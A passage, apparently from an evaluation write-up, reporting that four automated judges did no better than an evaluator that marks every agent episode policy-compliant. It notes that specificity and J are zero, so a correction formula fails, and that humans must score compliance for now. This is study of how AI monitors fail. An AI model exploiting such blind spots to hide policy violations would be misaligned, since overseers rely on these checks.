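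None of the four did better on company policy than a trivial evaluator that marks every episode as compliant. That evaluator is usually right when violations are rare, but its specificity and J are both zero, so the correction formula would divide by zero. Developers need to find a judge that can detect violations before they can calibrate it. Expert labels are already useful for finding one, but until developers do, people will have to score policy compliance themselves.
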